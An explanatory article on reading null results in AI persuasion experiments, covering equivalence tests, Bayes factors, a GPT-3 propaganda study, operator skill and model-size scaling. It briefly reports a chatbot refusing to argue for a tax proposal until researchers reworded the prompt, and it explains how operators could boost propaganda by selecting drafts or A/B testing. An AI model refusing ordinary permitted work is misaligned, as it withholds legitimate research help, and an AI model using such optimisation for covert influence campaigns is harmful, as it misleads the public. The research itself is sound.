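# Null results in AI persuasion experiments and what they say about later systems

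## What a null result in a persuasion experiment can show

Experiments on AI persuasion measure whether text from an artificial intelligence changes what people believe or do. The AI is nearly always a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can write an essay or hold a conversation. Topics include tax policy, conspiracy theories and charitable giving. Many of these experiments have found sizeable shifts in opinion. Others have found no detectable effect, or have found that the AI did no better than a human, a simpler message or a smaller model. Both kinds of finding are called null results, meaning that the measured difference could not be distinguished from zero.

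People use null results to forecast how persuasive later models will be. If one model persuaded people no better than a leaflet did, what that implies about the next model depends on what the null result established. This is often less than the headline suggests, though sometimes it is a good deal.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit participants, usually through an online panel that pays them, and ask each one how much they agree with a statement. Participants answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and their score is often the average of several questions. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a group. People in the treatment group read a message from the AI or talk with it. People in the control group get nothing, or chat with an AI about something harmless. Afterwards, everybody answers the same questions again.

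The persuasive effect is the average change in attitude or behaviour that the treatment causes, relative to the control group. Researchers state it in percentage points. An effect of 5 means the treatment group ended 5 points higher on the scale, on average, than it would have without the treatment. The effect would also be 5 if half the group moved 10 points and the other half didn't move, so it is not the percentage of people who changed their minds.

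Random assignment lets researchers identify causes. With enough people, the groups start out alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference at the end comes either from the treatment or from chance. Researchers need a control group because attitudes can change without the treatment. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a chatbot argued with Americans against conspiracy theories they believed, and their belief fell by 14.6 points. Belief also fell by 1.4 points in the control group, who had only chatted about firefighters, pets or the American medical system, presumably because people selected for high scores tend to score a little lower the second time. The persuasive effect was therefore about 13 points.

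### Which comparison came out null

"No effect" in a headline can refer to quite different experiments. The question an experiment tests depends on its comparator, which is whatever the researchers compared the AI with.

| Comparison | The question | What a null leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI against no message, or an unrelated chat | Does this AI persuade at all? | Whether another prompt, topic or audience would show an effect |
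| AI against a human, or an advert that humans made | Does swapping the human for the AI alter the result? | Both may persuade strongly, or neither may; the AI may still be far cheaper |
| Personalised message against generic message | Do details about the reader add anything? | How persuasive the generic message already is |
| Conversation against static message (a single text to read) | Does the back-and-forth add anything? | How persuasive the single text already is |
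| Large model against small model | Does size add anything? | Whether a different kind of training or prompting would |

A null result is evidence that a system fails to persuade only when the comparison is with no message. Other null results concern how much one treatment adds over another, and they can occur even when the AI is very persuasive. Costello and colleagues, for example, tested a full conversation with the AI and a single tailored message to which participants could not reply. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but the message alone cut belief by about 10 points relative to the control group, which is a large effect by the standards of the field.

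Increments are also harder to measure, because they tend to be smaller than the effects they add to. Precision grows only with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting a difference one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people. An experiment big enough to show that a chatbot persuades people can easily be much too small to show whether personalising it helps.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

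A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. Researchers call the result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. If it is above 5%, the data are compatible with zero, but they may be just as compatible with a difference that matters. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) point out in *Replication of "null results"* that a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size will miss a real effect of that size one time in five, and smaller studies will miss it more often.

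Researchers often mistake a non-significant test for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in a single psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant test.

A confidence interval is more useful. It is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For large samples, the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. The standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the study with fresh participants. The 95% interval around a null always includes zero, so results with intervals of −1 to 1 and −15 to 15 are both "not significant". The first is more informative because fewer effect sizes are compatible with the data.

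#### The minimum detectable effect

Before running a study, researchers can work out the minimum detectable effect: the smallest true effect that the design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. The calculation has two steps. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate counts as significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The estimate will land above the truth about half the time and below it the other half, so the study will detect the effect only about half the time, as *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) explains in a derivation that applies well beyond weather. To raise the chance to 80%, the true effect has to sit a further 0.84 standard errors out. The sum is 2.8 standard errors. Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, a set of economics lecture slides, writes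 it in terms a planner can use:

$$\text{MDE} \approx 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{P(1-P)}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

Here N is the number of participants, P the share of them in the treatment group, and σ² the variance of the outcome.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and varied what people learned about the chatbot beforehand. Two of the three groups, 1,003 people in all, differed only in whether participants saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI. Final attitudes had a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 4.8 points for the label. The researchers also measured attitudes before the conversation. Adjusting for these and for the policy under discussion lowered the standard error to 1.23 and the minimum detectable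 effect to about 3.4 points, roughly the same improvement as doubling the sample.

#### The smallest effect of interest

Whether 3.4 points is good enough depends on the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter for the decision at hand. Researchers should set this threshold before they see the data. A one-point shift may be trivial to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's advice but decisive to someone worried about a close election.

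The units used to report a null result can make an experiment look more sensitive than it was. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), which is about software rather than persuasion by AI, describes a field experiment that found no effect of inflated download counts on later downloads. Its minimum detectable effect was about 0.03 standard deviations, which seems very small. But this equaled 83% of average downloads, because a few extremely popular packages make the standard deviation very large. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect that was very large relative to the average.

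Researchers choose the smallest effect of interest mostly by judgement, and they seldom have much evidence to guide them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) set it at 0.15 standard deviations, a quarter of the chatbot's persuasive effect in a pilot. The paper states that there was "no scientific justification for this number". Many other studies have no better justification for theirs but don't disclose it.

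#### The equivalence test

A researcher who has chosen a smallest effect of interest can use an equivalence test to check whether the true effect lies inside a margin around zero set in advance. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true effect is at or above the top of the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is at or below the bottom. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, the effect counts as too small to matter. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail.

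Lakens points out that running both a significance test and an equivalence test gives four possible outcomes. An effect can be different from zero, equivalent to zero for practical purposes, both (a real but negligible effect, common in huge samples), or neither. Lakens calls the last outcome undetermined, and a great many null results are of this kind.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on AI labels produced a more informative null result. They had registered an equivalence margin of 3.7 points in advance, and the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well within that margin. The result is also believable because support for the policy rose by more than 12 points over the conversation, which left ample room for a label to reduce persuasion. A third group, who read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, moved about half as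 far, which showed that the design could detect a drop. That group served as a positive control, a treatment known to work that researchers include to show that their design can detect an effect, although nobody knew beforehand that this one would work. The conclusion still depends on the margin, since the same data would have narrowly failed the test if the margin had been 2 points.

Equivalence tests with tight margins need large samples. Lakens calculates that, when the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing takes 429 people per group with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and 1,713 with a margin of 0.1. Studies not designed for such a test can fail it even when the margin is wide. Pawel and colleagues re-examined 15 null results in cancer biology that other laboratories had repeated. Eleven counted as successful replications under the rule that both studies should be non-significant,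 but only four did under an equivalence test with a very generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations.

#### The Bayes factor

Some researchers prefer to ask how much the data should shift belief between two hypotheses. The Bayes factor for the null is the probability of the data if the effect is zero, divided by their probability if it is not:

$$\text{BF}_{01} = \frac{\Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{\Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

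A Bayes factor of 1 means that the data favour neither hypothesis. By convention, 3 counts as substantial evidence for no effect and 10 as strong. The hypothesis in the denominator, "some effect", doesn't specify a size, so the researcher has to supply a prior distribution describing which effects would be plausible if there were one. A different prior gives a different Bayes factor.

Costello and colleagues used Bayes factors to assess their many nulls. When they told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, the Bayes factor was 9.1 in favour of no difference in the effect, which is close to "strong" evidence. But the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of the confidence interval) for the difference ran from −3.7 to 4.9 points, when the whole effect of the standard conversation in that experiment was 10.9. They report that these comparisons had 80% power only for differences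 of 6 to 7 points, more than half the standard effect. A high Bayes factor favours a difference of exactly zero over a broad spread of alternatives, but it does not confine the difference to a small range. The evidence was weaker still when they compared the conversation with the single message, with a Bayes factor of 2.1, and that comparison is best read as unresolved.

### Two nulls from one study

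In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues randomly assigned people to text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing advanced AI) and the University of Oxford, also had two null results that look alike at first sight.

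The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and study their own transcripts. When these debaters tried again, their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The researchers also limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's and compared it with the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Neither result is significant.

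Suppose, for illustration, that 2 points is the smallest difference of interest. The published figures are enough for an equivalence test, because the intervals are based on the normal distribution and were not widened to allow for the number of comparisons. A 95% interval is therefore 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors wide. For coaching, that interval is 3.0 points wide, so the standard error is 3.0 / 3.92 = 0.77. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 1.26 points, either side of the middle of the published interval, from about −0.3 to 2.3. For the speed-limited AI, the 95% interval is 3.3 points wide, so the standard error is 0.84 and the 90% interval extends 1.38 points either side, from about −1.4 to 1.3.

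| | Coaching the debaters | Speed-limited AI against coached debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate (points) | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 95% interval, as published | −0.5 to 2.5 | −1.7 to 1.6 |
| Standard error, derived | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 90% interval, derived | −0.3 to 2.3 | −1.4 to 1.3 |
| Inside a margin of ±2? | No | Yes |
| Minimum detectable effect, derived | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Only the speed-limited AI passes. With that margin, we can say that it and the coached debaters were practically equal in this experiment, but we can't say that coaching was useless. The estimated benefit of coaching is midway between 0 and 2 points, so the data are as compatible with a 2-point benefit as with none. A 2-point benefit would matter, because the debaters had moved people by 8.3 points before coaching. These conclusions depend on the margin, since both nulls would pass at 2.5 points and neither would at 1 point.

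Coaching is the null that fails, even though the bottom row of the table gives it the smaller minimum detectable effect. A reader who went by that figure alone would think it the more informative null. But a minimum detectable effect describes the design. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) remarks of its own power calculations for a study of peer review that such figures do not show "what the data have excluded". Readers need the interval to see that.

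Bayes factors lead to a similar conclusion. With a normal prior centered on zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the formula in Pawel and colleagues gives factors in favor of the null of 1.3 for coaching and 2.6 for the speed-limited AI, both below the conventional threshold of 3 for "substantial" evidence. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the factors rise to 2.9 and 6.0. The evidence for the null is stronger for the speed-limited AI under both priors, but whether it counts as substantial depends on what effects one thought plausible beforehand.

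The coaching result has another weakness that intervals don't account for. The researchers compared the debaters after coaching with the debaters in an earlier study, rather than assigning some to coaching and others to none. If the participants had become harder or easier to persuade in the meantime, the comparison would mix that change with the effect of coaching.

### What the interval leaves out

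All of these tools deal only with sampling error, the variation in the estimate that comes from which people happened to take part. The interval shows how much the estimate might vary if the same researchers repeated the experiment with the same model, the same prompt and similar people. Adding participants narrows the interval, and with an unlimited number it would shrink to a single value, but that value would still describe only the set-up that was tested.

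A second uncertainty is whether the result will hold as systems, prompts and the people who use them change. Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools and training to bring out the most a model can do. The operator is the person or group that prompts the model, selects and edits its output, and deploys it. Better elicitation or a more skilful operator may produce a different result from the one in the study, and the width of the interval doesn't show how different. Testing 10,000 people instead of 500 would narrow the interval but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about next year's model.

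A small change in setup can greatly change how persuasive an AI appears. The upper end of the interval for the speed-limited AI's advantage over the coached debaters was 1.6 points. In the same study, the AI without those limits beat the same debaters by 4.1 points. That is far above the first interval, which applied only to the speed-limited AI. Prompts can matter just as much. When Costello and colleagues told their AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the fall in belief shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8. A team that had tested only that prompt would have underestimated how persuasive the model could be.

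Persuasion can also weaken over time. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their chatbot, a GPT-5.6 model, refused to argue for one tax proposal in 5 of 10 test runs until they reworded it. A later model with stricter training might refuse more often, and audiences might grow wary. How long a null result continues to hold, known as its temporal validity, is an empirical question that the original study's statistics cannot settle.

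"Persuasive power" can mean three different things, which are a model's capability, its measured effect and its influence in the world. Capability is what the model could achieve with the best possible elicitation. The measured effect is what it did achieve with one prompt, on certain topics, with a certain audience and against a certain comparator. Influence in the world depends on the measured effect, how long any change lasts, and exposure, meaning whether, how often and for how long people encounter the persuasive content.

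If a persuasion experiment is sound, a large measured effect proves that the system can persuade, at least for that audience. A single null result shows only that this attempt did not reveal the capability. Repeated nulls from skilled teams who tried hard to find an effect are stronger evidence, and they lower the odds that the system has a large undetected capability.

A chatbot can strongly persuade the people who talk with it and still have little influence on a population if few people use it. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who talks with it by 10 points, but only one adult in fifty does so. The average adult then moves by 0.2 points. Researchers who tested the conversation would find a large effect, while researchers who offered the chatbot to a whole town and polled everybody would very probably get a null, and both results could be correct. Survey experiments are designed to ensure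 exposure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete at least two rounds of chat before continuing, and they note that people could simply ignore the chatbot in a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about their own conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes and would be hard to reproduce among unpaid people. When they went back to their participants 5 to 10 months later, an AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

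## GPT-3 propaganda and the skill of the people using it

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, the leading language model was GPT-3. It had no chat window and continued whatever text the user typed, so its output depended heavily on that text. That month, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could write propaganda that changes minds, and how much a person could improve the result (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024).

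The study began with six real articles of 151 to 308 words, which journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. One claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. For each topic, the experimenters gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original that made its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. They collected three GPT-3 articles per topic, eighteen in all, and discarded drafts only for being too short or too long.

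The participants were 8,221 American adults. Each rated their agreement with the main claims on four topics without reading about them, which supplied the control data. Each then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims. The main outcome was the percentage of people who agreed or strongly agreed, so the points below are percentages of people, not points on an attitude scale. Average agreement on a 0 to 100 scale showed similar patterns.

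| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Rise over control | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% | | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | +23.0 | |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | +19.1 | −3.9 |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | +21.2 | −1.8 |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% | +22.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-3, edited prompt, best of three per topic | 52.7% | +28.3 | +5.3 |

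GPT-3 clearly persuaded people. Without human help, it was slightly less persuasive than the propagandists, a statistically significant difference. The comparisons with the propagandists gave null results only when a person helped GPT-3.

Goldstein and colleagues plot their confidence intervals without printing the numbers, but the interval for the 3.9-point gap can be roughly estimated. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel count 4,116 participants in the comparison between GPT-3 and the original articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). If half of them read each kind of article, and each person counts once, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 7 points.

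### What the human editor added

The simplest intervention was to have someone read all eighteen GPT-3 articles and discard any that didn't make the intended claim in the title or body. Two didn't. If every article is counted equally, the averages imply that only about 27% of the people who read those two agreed with the claim, hardly more than the average for people who had read nothing. Most of GPT-3's apparent weakness relative to the originals may therefore have come from these two articles, which argued for something else.

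After removing them, Goldstein and colleagues describe GPT-3 as equally persuasive to the original propaganda. That claim is too strong, because with a standard error like the one above, the remaining 1.8-point gap would have an interval from about −1 to 5 points, which includes the original 3.9-point gap.

In a second intervention, the researchers edited the prompt. They corrected typos and grammatical mistakes in the example articles, which were real propaganda, and replaced the excerpt from the original article with their own plain statement of the claim. Agreement rose to 46.4%, again not significantly different from the figure for the original propaganda.

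The highest figure, 52.7%, came from editing the prompt and then keeping, for each topic, whichever of the three articles had produced the most agreement among participants. Stafford, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a newsletter review that shares the paper's title, objects that this comparison is meaningless because dropping the lowest-scoring articles has to raise the average of the rest. He is right that the method inflates the result. Suppose that 300 people (an invented number) read each article and that all three articles on a topic were equally persuasive. Chance alone would still make the top one look about 2.4 points better than the average. The measured gain was 6.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it, but 52.7% is too high an estimate of the agreement those articles would produce among new readers. The usual remedy is to choose the best articles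 using half of the participants and measure their effect on the other half.

These figures are easy to mix up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large review of research on the risks of advanced AI, lists the experiment's effects as 21.2 points for AI and 23 for humans. The 21.2 (45.6 minus 24.4) is the effect after a person had removed the two stray articles. The effect for everything GPT-3 wrote was 19.1 points. Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), a news article from the university institute that funded the research, attributes a figure of nearly 53% to editing the prompt and discarding articles that missed the point, but in the paper that figure required picking the best-performing articles.

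### Was it a lower bound?

Goldstein and colleagues argue that their estimates may be a lower bound on the relative persuasive potential of language models. Companies had already released larger models by the time the paper appeared, and the researchers expected these to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's. They also note that participants read only one article, whereas a campaign could show people many versions of the same story that seem to come from separate sources. Propagandists could use the money saved on writing to set up fake accounts and news sites that hide who is behind them.

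The argument that more capable models would write more persuasive propaganda is plausible. The argument about volume depends on how much propaganda people read, which this experiment did not vary. Producing text cheaply doesn't guarantee more readers, and a second article may change readers' views less than the first.

Other features of the design may have made GPT-3 look more persuasive. The original propaganda was a weak comparison, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy and only 52.4% thought it well written. Matching it doesn't show that GPT-3 can match a good writer, and Goldstein and colleagues call for comparisons with experts in a later policy brief. The topics also left a lot of room to change readers' opinions. Goldstein told Stanford HAI that many people know little about these foreign policy questions, and that AI propaganda might move opinions less on a question like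 which candidate to vote for in a two-party election.

Stafford also suspects that some participants were repeating what they had just read, without much conviction. That would inflate the effect of any article compared with no article. It matters less when comparing GPT-3's articles with the originals, because both groups had just read an article making the case, except for readers of the two articles that did not.

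### Why choosing among drafts helps

A campaign doesn't have to publish the average draft. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) treats teams in which people review and approve a model's output, without writing it themselves, as a more likely arrangement than full automation. How much such a reviewer adds depends on how many drafts there are, how much they differ and how well the reviewer can tell them apart. If true effects follow a normal distribution, and the reviewer's scores have a straight-line relationship with them, then

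$$\text{expected gain} = r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, r is the correlation between the reviewer's scores and those effects, and m<sub>n</sub> is the average of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five draws.

In an invented case, the true effects of the drafts have a standard deviation (σ) of 2 points. A reviewer with perfect judgement who picks the best of five drafts gains 2 × 1.16, or about 2.3 points, over a draft taken at random. If the reviewer's scores correlate only 0.3 with the true effects, the gain is 0.3 × 2.3, or about 0.7 points.

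| Drafts to choose from | Gain with perfect judgement | Gain with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

*All figures are in points and rest on the invented standard deviation of 2.*

Extra drafts bring diminishing returns, and going from five to a hundred roughly doubles the gain. A reviewer who kept to five drafts, but whose judgement correlated with persuasiveness at 0.6 instead of 0.3, would do almost as well. Good judgement could therefore help a lot, if reviewers have it.

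### Can people tell which messages persuade?

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. In late 2022 they had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 write messages in favour of a public smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. Some participants read one of these messages, while others read one that an earlier participant with no special expertise had picked from a set of five.

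The picked messages did better by 1.45 points in the first study and 0.52 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 100. The pooled gain was 0.94 points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.88. This is a null result, but it only just misses significance at the 5% level (p = 0.052). The separate studies, however, had Bayes factors of 7.6 and 22.8 in favour of no difference.

The interval is more informative here. It excludes a gain of more than about 2 points, but even a gain of 0.94 would be large relative to the effect of the unpicked messages, which moved people by only 3.6 points in the first study and 1.8 in the second. If the drafts differed by the hypothetical 2 points, a gain of 0.94 would imply a correlation of about 0.4 between lay judgement and true effect, and the interval would allow anything from 0 to 0.8. Whether ordinary people can pick persuasive AI messages remains unresolved.

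Experts may be better than laypeople at predicting how well a message will work. *Politicizing mask-wearing* describes a forecasting exercise from the pandemic in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages about masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. Forecasts correlated with the results, although every group overestimated the messages' effects.

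*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports less encouraging results from another pandemic project. Participants in two pre-tests rated many short messages for persuasiveness, and several scored significantly higher than a control message. But when the researchers tested whether four messages changed people's intentions, none consistently beat a standard public health message across three studies. One that had seemed to work failed about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, possibly because the first success was a false positive. People wrote all of these messages, so these results are only indirect evidence about choosing among AI drafts.

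An operator who is bad at judging which messages will persuade people can test them instead. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) point to A/B testing, in which a marketer shows different versions of a message to different people and keeps the one that gets the better response. They expect that similar feedback could quickly improve a model's messages. An operator could also choose messages using a reward model, a program trained to score them. Both approaches can fail, because people may click on a message without changing their minds.

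### Does the operator still matter?

No published experiment seems to have given experts and novices the same model and compared how far their output moved people. Hackenburg and colleagues coached debaters to persuade people themselves, not to operate an AI. Hölbling and colleagues pooled existing studies and found that comparisons between AI and humans varied far more than chance would explain. They concluded that a model's success depends strongly on how people implement it. But they coded each experiment for features such as the model, topic and format, and not for who wrote the prompt or chose the output, so the pooled results don't help much in measuring the effect of the user's skill.

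The best evidence on professional operators comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-backed propaganda site that began using AI tools after it had already been publishing without them. *Generative propaganda* reports a preregistered survey experiment that compared the site's articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, the site produced significantly more articles, and they did not become less persuasive. The earlier and later articles covered different stages of the war, which makes the comparison less reliable. The experiment also tested only the work of professionals who adopted AI, so it can't show how amateurs would do with the same tools.

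There is a good argument that operator skill matters less as models improve. Stanford HAI predicted in 2024 that newer models would need less human intervention, and this looks right for the crudest kind of human help, throwing out failed articles. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, gave three later models a simple instruction to write propaganda for 1,000 claims. A classifier labelled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. But the classifier detects style, not whether an article changes anyone's mind. It also labelled as propaganda a quarter of the articles Mistral wrote when asked for something neutral.

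Good prompts are easy to copy. In most of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to supply information, the strategy that earlier research had found most effective. They published their prompts word for word, so a novice can copy one and get much of the benefit of an expert's work without the skill.

The operator still matters. A poor instruction can weaken a capable model, as Costello and colleagues found when they told theirs to avoid evidence and reasoning. Prompting also has limits that take work to get around. When Hackenburg and colleagues wanted messages as short as a debater's, some models wrote too much and others too little, so the researchers had to keep adjusting the target length during the experiment.

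The gap between careless and competent operators is probably narrowing, because models make fewer gross errors and anyone can copy a good prompt. The gap between competent and exceptional operators is much harder to judge. A null result from a team that used a well-tested prompt is decent evidence about what most people could do with that model, but weaker evidence about a campaign that can write hundreds of drafts, try them on real audiences and keep the few that work.

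## Model size: diminishing returns across 24 language models

A skilled operator can make a model more persuasive, and a larger model might be more persuasive too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the effect of size in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, a preprint they posted in June 2024. They published a revised version in the journal PNAS in March 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. Hackenburg also led the later contest between AI and champion debaters.

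The researchers compared 24 models and measured size by the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The smallest model had 70 million. The largest were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, two of the leading commercial models of the time. Their sizes are unknown, so the researchers assumed a deliberately low 300 billion parameters for each. The other 22 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers trained these on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison.

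Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, including border restrictions, assisted suicide and the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one static message, written by an AI or a human, or no message, and then asked how much they supported the policy.

The AI messages moved people by 5.77 points on average. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which an earlier experiment had shown to be persuasive. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which is less than a fortieth of their assumed size.

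### Why people found the result reassuring

Industry leaders had warned that models would become increasingly persuasive. If a model forty times larger did no better, the next, larger generation might not do much better either. Bocconi University, where one of the authors works, announced that "the AI persuasion apocalypse may not be imminent". Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages. They changed "will" to "may" in the published abstract.

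The diminishing returns were reassuring only about future models. A 7-billion-parameter model that persuades about as well as a human writer is cheap to run and hard to control, and the researchers warned that this could let a wider range of people run influence campaigns.

The null results between individual models are also weaker evidence than they look. The researchers spread a quarter of the AI readers across the fourteen smallest models, so only about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B, against about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. The study's fit statistics imply that attitudes had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the minimum detectable effect for this comparison is about 5 points. The researchers' curve for all 24 models predicts a gap of 4.7 points between models of these sizes, which the study could easily have missed. The curve is better evidence than any single comparison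 because it uses all the models.

### The logarithmic curve

The researchers had planned to describe the relationship between size and persuasiveness with a logarithm:

$$\text{effect} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

The estimated gain was 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.87. Multiplying by 2.303 gives the base-10 slope b, about 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3.

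Every tenfold increase adds the same amount because log<sub>10</sub>(10N) = 1 + log<sub>10</sub>(N). Multiplying the size by ten raises the logarithm by 1 and the effect by b, whatever the starting size. But each step requires ten times as many extra parameters as the one before:

| Increase in parameters | Parameters added | Predicted gain (points) | Gain per billion added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion to 7 billion | 6.3 billion | 2.9 | 0.46 |
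| 7 billion to 70 billion | 63 billion | 2.9 | 0.046 |
| 70 billion to 700 billion | 630 billion | 2.9 | 0.0046 |

This is what "diminishing returns" means here. The returns are not trivial, since 2.9 points is half the average effect of a message.

The constant a is harder to estimate. The paper assigns the average effect of 5.77 points to a model of 37.9 billion parameters, which makes a about 1.2 when parameters are in billions. But 37.9 billion looks like the ordinary average of the sizes, which the two largest models raise. The usual way of fitting such a curve would assign the 5.77 points to a model with fewer than 18 billion parameters, and a would be at least 2.1. Changing a moves the whole curve up or down without changing the gain from a tenfold increase in size, so the formula is more reliable for predicting differences between models than the effect of any one model.

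### Extrapolating to larger models

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, and this one rises by 2.9 points with every tenfold increase in model size. To find evidence of a ceiling, the researchers had to show that gains shrink faster than a logarithm implies. They first added squared and cubed terms to the planned analysis to detect this extra flattening, but neither term was significant. They then tried other curves in an unplanned analysis. A log-logistic curve fit best. It is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of model size and levels off at the top.

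| Curve | AIC, relative to best | BIC, relative to best | Gain from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.25 points |
| Logarithmic | +9.4 | +1.5 | 5.8 points (derived from the planned slope) |
| Power law | +11.3 | +3.5 | perhaps as much as 5 points |

AIC and BIC are scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra flexibility, and lower is better. The log-logistic curve wins clearly on AIC but only narrowly on BIC, which penalises flexibility more heavily. The forecasts differ by several points, even though the curves fit the existing data almost equally well. (The logarithmic forecast uses a slope that the researchers estimated by a different method, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.)

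The reassuring forecast of about one point therefore depends on choosing the log-logistic curve. That choice is reasonable, and the curve's lead on AIC grows to between 15 and 25 if GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest. But the planned analysis alone would have supported a much less reassuring forecast.

### Coherence as an explanation for the size advantage

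The researchers wanted to know why larger models were more persuasive. They scored every message for "task completion", giving one point if it was legible, one if it was on topic and one if it argued for the correct side. Two of them rated 200 messages by hand and agreed on 97% of the judgements. GPT-4 agreed with the human ratings 96% of the time, so they used it to score the rest.

Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 on task completion had no estimated persuasive effect. Persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not significantly predict which models persuaded. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

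On this account, small models persuaded less because they sometimes wrote gibberish, went off topic or argued for the wrong side, like the two GPT-3 articles that missed the point. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the maximum score of 3, so larger models couldn't become more persuasive by avoiding these faults.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers did not randomly assign task completion, so it may simply accompany some other quality that they did not measure, and they caution that the inference is tentative. The perfect scores show that the best models had stopped making gross errors, but a three-point checklist cannot distinguish a competent argument from a brilliant one, so messages with perfect scores could still have plenty of room for improvement.

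### The estimated ceiling of 12 points

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 12 points for static messages, averaged across issues. None of their models were trained to persuade. They say the ceiling could be higher for models that were, and that their findings may therefore be a lower bound on what a single AI message can achieve. Such training could raise the effect at every model size without changing how quickly the gains from size diminish.

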